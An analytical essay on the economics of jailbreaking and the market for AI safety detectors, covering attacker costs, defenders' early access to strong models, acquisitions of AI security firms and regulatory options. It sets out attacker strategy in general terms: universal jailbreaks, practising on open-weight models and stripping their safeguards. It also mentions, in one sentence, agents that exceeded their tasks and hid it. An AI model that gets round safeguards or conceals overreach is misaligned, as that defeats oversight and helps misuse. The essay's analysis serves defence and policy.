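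Many serious attacks also need more than one answer. OpenAI argues that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the work grows rapidly for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each one. Even if a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each harmful step, independent of the others, an attacker would complete a 50-step task undetected about 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because it works at every step, which is why developers put so much effort into finding universal jailbreaks first.

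Attackers can avoid some of these costs by practising on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They can make thousands of attempts without a company seeing any of them. They can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies that people already have. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break. A technique developed on an open-weight model may not work against a commercial service with separate monitors, but the attacker will have used fewer accounts by the time they try it.

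An attacker who only wants an answer may not need to beat the best-defended service. If a $58 search breaks one capable model, a $14,000 defence on another mostly moves the misuse to the first, unless only the second can provide the help. The company with the better defence can therefore have a lead over its rivals while attackers remain almost as well off as before.

Automation helps both attackers and defenders, but it may reduce the usefulness of some archives more than others. Fingerprints of known abuse images have stayed useful because, as Kelley and colleagues note, people historically circulated the same few hundred thousand images. Image generators can make new images that match none of those fingerprints. In 2023, one viral meme gave the US clearing house its first day with a million reports, and staff could cope only because software grouped the copies together. A million different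 generated images would be much harder to handle.

A large developer can also automate the search for weaknesses in its own safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak from that search, the model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks when its safeguards were off, 10% when they were on, and none after further fixes. Few attackers could afford a search on that scale. But UK AISI's testers still found other ways around the safeguards, so a developer that searches far more than its attackers can still miss a weakness that one of them finds.

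### A head start from stronger models

Defenders can also get ahead without relying on detection data, by using a stronger model before attackers have one. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, only to selected partners for defensive work. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

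Even a short lead of this kind can have lasting results. A detector has to recognise each new attempt to exploit a software flaw, but once an organisation repairs the flaw, attackers can't use it there again, however they disguise the attempt. A few months of early access could therefore protect an organisation for years, if it installs the repairs and doesn't introduce as many new flaws as it repairs.

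A developer can't control how long the head start lasts. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 matched an earlier Mythos model in UK AISI's cyberattack tests and was already available to the public while Anthropic still restricted Mythos to a small group. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by rating a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe before the flaw was discovered in 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects it.

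Governments and companies both expect defenders to have little time. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They added that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*).

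In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar warning. The full text, in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, refers to a "defenders' window" for repairing old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks become much more common. The signatories call for shared threat intelligence and for giving more defenders access to capable models, especially those who run hospitals and water systems. They want security companies to judge progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. These are better measures of a lead over attackers than the amount of abuse data a company holds.

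Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, so they stand to gain if organisations follow their advice. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out that the signatories made no specific commitments or investments and set no deadlines. Early access also helps only organisations that can act on it. A water company may learn about a flaw months before attackers do, but if it can't shut down the affected equipment to install a fix, it will have to find another way to keep attackers out.

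## Whether detection data concentrate the market for AI safety tools

Most organisations that use AI rely on the safeguards that come with a model or buy protection from another company, rather than building their own detectors. If detection data gave sellers a lasting lead, the seller with the most records should get further ahead of its competitors, which would eventually close or sell themselves to a larger company. Larger security companies bought at least four specialists in AI security in the second half of 2025, but the buyers' accounts and statements suggest they wanted staff and products more than attack records.

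### Who sells detection in late 2026

Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run detectors on their own services. Customers get these automatically, but they protect only that developer's models. Cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, offer filters for the various models they host. Security companies sell AI protection alongside firewalls and antivirus software, while specialists sell mainly AI protection. Anyone can download a free detector, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard or Meta's Llama Guard. Independent evaluators test safeguards but don't usually sell them.

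Shares of revenue would describe this market badly because the detectors that come free with popular chatbots have no price of their own, but two sellers' figures give a sense of scale. Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that the security company's AI protection product, Prisma AIRS, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within a year of going on general sale. It has more than 800 customers, so the average customer pays roughly $125,000 a year. Alice (2026), which tests AI models and sells detectors for them, is also close to $100 million, although part of that comes from protecting social media platforms. Both companies want to look as if they are growing fast, but two sellers of similar size don't suggest that one company already dominates the market.

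Alice, called ActiveFence until early 2026, has built its business on the argument that detection data give a company an advantage. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) describes how Alice's analysts spent years tracking fraud rings and extremist networks on consumer platforms and recording their findings in a dataset called Rabbit Hole. In August 2026, Alice raised $140 million, bringing its total funding to $280 million. "The loop gets stronger with every observed attack and every new customer," said Eric Levine of Apax Digital, which led the round and so has a financial interest in the claim. Alice plans to spend some of the money on more staff for Rabbit Hole to keep up with attacks that change daily. The company therefore seems to expect its lead to depend more on new records, and on people to collect them, than on an archive that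 goes back to 2018.

Earlier that month, Zenity, an Israeli start-up that monitors AI agents, raised $125 million (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*). Investors put $265 million into two independent specialists in one month. They presumably don't expect the companies with the biggest archives to take the whole market soon, though some may hope to sell their shares to one of those companies. Alice's new investors included SentinelOne, a security company that had already bought one specialist.

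### What the buyers' accounts show

When one company buys another, its accountants divide the price among the assets it acquired. Three companies that bought AI security specialists have published this breakdown. Palo Alto Networks (2025) bought Protect AI in July 2025. SentinelOne (2026), whose software protects computers from intruders, bought Prompt Security that September. F5, which manages traffic between applications and their users, bought CalypsoAI the same month (*Form 10-Q*, 2026).

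| Specialist | Buyer | Price | Goodwill | Technology | Customer relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $634.5 million | $515.8 million | $70.0 million | None listed |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | $160.2 million | $131.3 million | $20.0 million | $1.6 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $145.2 million | $114.2 million | $16.9 million | None listed |

Goodwill, the part of the price that accountants can't assign to a separate asset, makes up about four fifths of each price. The rest is cash and other assets, minus liabilities. Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne attributed most of the goodwill to the workforce and the expected benefits of combining the businesses. None of the three listed attack data as an asset.

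The data could still have had some value. A buyer may count a dataset as part of the technology, and F5 notes that its goodwill includes intangible assets that don't qualify to be listed separately. But all technology, including any data counted with it, made up at most an eighth of each price.

Accounts like these can show when a buyer wanted something specific. In 2024, Palo Alto Networks paid $1.14 billion for parts of IBM's QRadar security business, and valued the customer relationships at $464 million and the technology at $12 million. With Protect AI, it seems to have wanted the staff. It issued $106.5 million of share awards to replace Protect AI's own, and treated $79.4 million of them as pay for future work, more than it assigned to Protect AI's technology.

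The buyers also had to estimate how long the technology would stay useful. SentinelOne estimated two years for Prompt Security, but five for Observo, another start-up it bought in the same month. F5 estimated about four years for CalypsoAI, and Palo Alto Networks estimated five for Protect AI. These figures are accounting judgements, not measurements of how quickly the technology becomes less useful, but they don't suggest that the buyers expected an advantage lasting a decade.

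### Gandalf as a test case

Check Point's purchase of Lakera is the acquisition most likely to have been made for data, since Lakera had collected more than 80 million attack patterns through its password game, Gandalf, but Check Point's statements only partly support that motive. In its press release, Check Point lists Gandalf as one of Lakera's four main strengths, along with protection designed for AI, low error rates and support for more than 100 languages. When the chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, explained the choice, he named "AI-native security, superior precision, and speed at scale". Check Point also wrote in a blog post that Lakera adds "products, technology, and team", without mentioning Gandalf.

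Zafrir later praised Lakera's 15 PhDs and mathematicians for building "a remarkable model", according to *Expect acquisitions to increase*, an article on the Israeli business news site CTech. *Expect acquisitions to increase* also reports that millions of user interactions keep the model up to date, so the data may contribute to the product's quality. Lakera's customers were a smaller reason for the acquisition. Lakera had some large clients, but Check Point already protects more than 100,000 organisations and could sell Lakera's product to them.

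CTech reports that Check Point evaluated more than 20 start-ups before choosing Lakera. Lakera was the one with a famous source of attack data, so the data may have mattered more than Zafrir's comments suggest. Another possible explanation is that the game had attracted good researchers and made the company well known.

Outsiders can't tell from the price whether Check Point bought Lakera mainly for its staff or its attack data. Press reports put the price at around $300 million, but Check Point (2026) reported a net cash payment of about $190 million and didn't divide it among Lakera's assets. That payment works out to about $2.7 million for each of Lakera's 70 or so employees, or less than $2.40 for each attack pattern.

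Early reports also overstated the price of other specialist companies. CTech reported that SentinelOne would pay about $250 million for Prompt Security, and F5 announced that it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. Some of the difference between these figures and the recorded prices may be pay for employees who stay, which accountants don't count as part of the price. When SentinelOne bought another start-up, PingSafe, for $83 million in 2024, it recorded a further $46.9 million in such pay.

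Check Point could measure how much the Gandalf game improves Lakera's detector by training a version without the game's attacks and comparing the two versions' errors on customers' traffic. The difference would probably be smaller than one would expect from the "80 million" figure, because players who all want the same password are likely to reuse the same methods.

### Companies with plenty of data still bought specialists

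Palo Alto Networks, which claims to block more than 30 billion attacks in a single day, bought the AI security firm Protect AI. CrowdStrike, which also has enormous numbers of records, announced that it would buy Pangea, another AI security firm, on the same day that Check Point announced the Lakera deal, according to SecurityWeek. If a leader can use data from one market to win another, as Prüfer and Schottmüller argue, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike should have been able to build excellent AI detectors themselves.

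Records of malware and network break-ins probably don't help much in recognising a jailbreak, which is ordinary text. Speed may also have mattered, since even a company with suitable data might prefer a finished product now to a better one in two years. Either way, the companies' archives were not enough for them to enter the new market without the specialists' help.

### Bundling, sales reach and access to models

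Bundling could concentrate the market even if every seller had the same detection data. Palo Alto Networks tells investors that a key part of its strategy is to get customers to replace separate security products with its packaged platforms. In one $53 million deal, a payments company committed a "high-seven-figures" sum to Prisma AIRS. Prisma AIRS brings in only about 1% of the company's $9.1 billion in recurring revenue from newer security products, so Palo Alto Networks could give it away and lose little revenue. A specialist that depends on selling its detector could not. Customers offered a free detector would need a strong reason to pay for another.

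A large company can also reach more buyers. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that the company has 75,000 customers and nearly ten times as many core salespeople as CyberArk, which it had agreed to buy for about $25 billion. A start-up the size of Lakera would gain even more than CyberArk from such a sales force, whether or not its data improved the buyer's other detectors. Only about 1% of Palo Alto Networks' customers have bought Prisma AIRS, so the company can grow for years just by selling to its existing customers.

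Some of this advantage comes from the customer's own data. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, told investors that customers of XSIAM, the company's monitoring system, can add new functions by querying data they already store there. This is close to what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. A customer would find it inconvenient to leave even if a rival had more attack records. A regulator could reduce that inconvenience by making it easier to move stored logs to another vendor, but not by forcing the company to share its attack records.

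Model developers have an advantage that outside vendors can't get by collecting more data. Cunningham and colleagues' first check takes little computing power because it reuses the model's internal activity, which only the company running the model can read. A vendor protecting the same closed model has to run a separate detector on the text, which takes more computing power and adds a delay (Lakera advertises less than 50 milliseconds). The developer's detector could therefore be much cheaper to run even if both companies had identical records.

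This advantage disappears with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can read its internal activity. Arora, who has a product to sell to businesses using such models, said in September 2026 that businesses had begun moving towards them over the previous 90 days. Any such move should create more work for outside vendors, because a business that downloads a model has to arrange its own monitoring.

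Developers can also decide which security companies get their most capable models. Palo Alto Networks says it was the first certified commercial partner for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and it uses the strongest cyber models available to test customers' defences. A specialist without this access could fall behind within months, however good its records were. Large customers may also require legal and privacy checks before a vendor can read their employees' prompts, and an established supplier has usually passed these already.

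Data on Prisma AIRS's customers and error rates should make it possible to tell these explanations apart, and Palo Alto Networks could publish both. If bundling matters most, the product should sell mainly to companies that already use other Palo Alto Networks products, and its results in independent tests should have little effect on sales. If detection data matter most, its error rates should fall as customers join, and it should also win buyers who use nothing else from the company. For now, bundling and sales reach are better supported, partly because the company itself credits them for its growth.

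### How a newcomer can get started

A start-up no longer has to begin without data. It can download gpt-oss-safeguard, write a policy and have a working detector before it has any customers. It can add attacks from public collections, of which Wu and Wei used 31, and use WildChat to set its thresholds. ROOST, a non-profit organisation that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, provides free safety software for online platforms, including tools for reviewing flagged content, so a start-up doesn't have to take engineers off the detector to build its own review system.

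Free tools make the market easier to enter but harder to profit from. If a free detector catches 90% of the attacks a customer cares about, a specialist can charge only for catching the remaining 10%, where private records of rare attacks are most likely to help. Established vendors might therefore keep the most profitable customers while newcomers compete for the rest.

Newcomers also depend on the large companies that release the free detectors. OpenAI can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but it can stop publishing new versions. A start-up using an old version would then need its own supply of recent attacks to keep its detector up to date. Lakera collects attacks through its game and Alice through its team of analysts, so neither needs a popular chatbot. Neither method is secret, although Alice's took years and a great deal of money.

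### Testers who work with several developers

Alice says it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and Cohere. A developer sees attacks on its own models, while a tester with several clients can see which methods work on all of their models. In November 2026, Alice published a comparison that no single developer could have made from its own traffic. It tested 14 image generators on 1,510 adversarial prompts, and half of the outputs were unsafe.

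Contracts probably stop a tester from giving one client's records to another. But a researcher who discovers a new kind of jailbreak while testing one company's model will still know it when testing another's. Developers who hire the same tester may therefore share knowledge without agreeing to, and their detectors should become more alike. As this happens, the tester becomes more important. If most developers relied on one firm, they could all miss the attacks its researchers hadn't thought of. Alice's figure doesn't show that most developers rely on one firm, because a developer can hire several testers at once.

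Non-profit and government evaluators have less reason to keep what they learn private. METR, an independent research organisation that tests models from several developers, has catalogued dozens of incidents in which AI agents went beyond the tasks they were given and sometimes tried to hide it. When such a catalogue is published, a small developer can learn from failures at companies it has no contact with. UK AISI and FAR.AI also publish what they learn, in the form of safeguard comparisons.

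However, evaluators depend on developers for the access they need to do useful work. A developer that worries about leaks can restrict what an evaluator sees or publishes. The evaluator may then know that two companies have the same weakness but not be allowed to tell either about the other. It could still ask both for permission to warn them, or publish a description of the weakness that identifies neither company.

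### What regulators could do

Regulators could examine purchases of companies that hold a lot of detection data. US law already requires a waiting period for some large deals, including Palo Alto Networks' purchase of CyberArk. A regulator could ask the buyer to train its detector with and without the target's records, and intervene if the combined data would give the buyer an advantage that rivals couldn't match. Because several companies can use the same records at once, the regulator could allow the deal if the buyer agrees to license the records to others.

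The 2025 purchases are not strong evidence that detection data concentrate the market. The buyers' accounts list no data, and the specialist firms they bought may have reached more customers as part of a larger company. Blocking such deals could also reduce the number of start-ups, since many investors fund them in the hope of selling to a larger company. A merger review limited to data might miss the greater risk that the buyer will bundle the detector with other products and prevent other specialists from selling theirs.

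Another option is to give smaller firms and researchers access to large companies' records. But Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Bing suggests that even a market leader's full data may bring only a modest average improvement, and the records contain private conversations. It would be safer to let outsiders submit detectors to a large platform, which would run them on real traffic and return only the error rates. This would solve small vendors' problem of measuring false alarms. However, a vendor might not want to hand its product to a competitor, so an independent evaluator would have to run the test, and somebody would have to pay for the computing power.

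Governments could also fund public datasets. A single collection would soon go out of date, as the jailbreak and malware studies found, so governments would have to fund new records every month. Attackers could download the dataset and check their prompts against it. Once every vendor had trained on the same examples, a high score on them would no longer show that a detector worked. A public body could reduce these problems by releasing some attacks after a delay and keeping others private for testing.

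The case for leaving the market alone is that it is still young. Independent specialists can raise money, free detectors are improving, and a remedy designed for today's products might not fit those of 2028. But bundling could drive out the specialists before anyone has the evidence to act. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a firm that dominates its market has little reason to keep improving. Regulators could at least collect figures on error rates, bundled sales and customers who switch vendors. This would cost little and show whether the market was starting to tip toward one firm.

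### When only the largest developers share

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange attack data covers six companies, all of them large. If each of them, and a seventh developer outside the group, has an independent 10% chance of seeing any given attack, sharing lets each member learn of roughly 47% of attacks while the outsider still sees 10%. Sharing therefore widens the gap between members and everyone else, even as it narrows the gaps among members.

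If the outsider joined, all seven could learn of roughly 52% of attacks. The outsider would gain 42 percentage points, while each existing member would gain only five. If the outsider saw 1% of attacks, each existing member would gain only about half a point. Existing members therefore have little reason to admit small companies, especially if each new member makes a leak more likely.

The outsider may also face more attacks, because people whose jailbreaks stop working on the leading models can try them elsewhere. The gap will be smaller if the outsider buys detection from a firm like Alice or builds its service on a member's protected model.

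The Forum could help smaller developers without making them members by telling them about each attack once its members have blocked it. Publishing the attack would be simplest, but it would also show attackers a method that still works on nonmembers' models. The Forum would first have to warn those companies privately and give them time to fix the problem.
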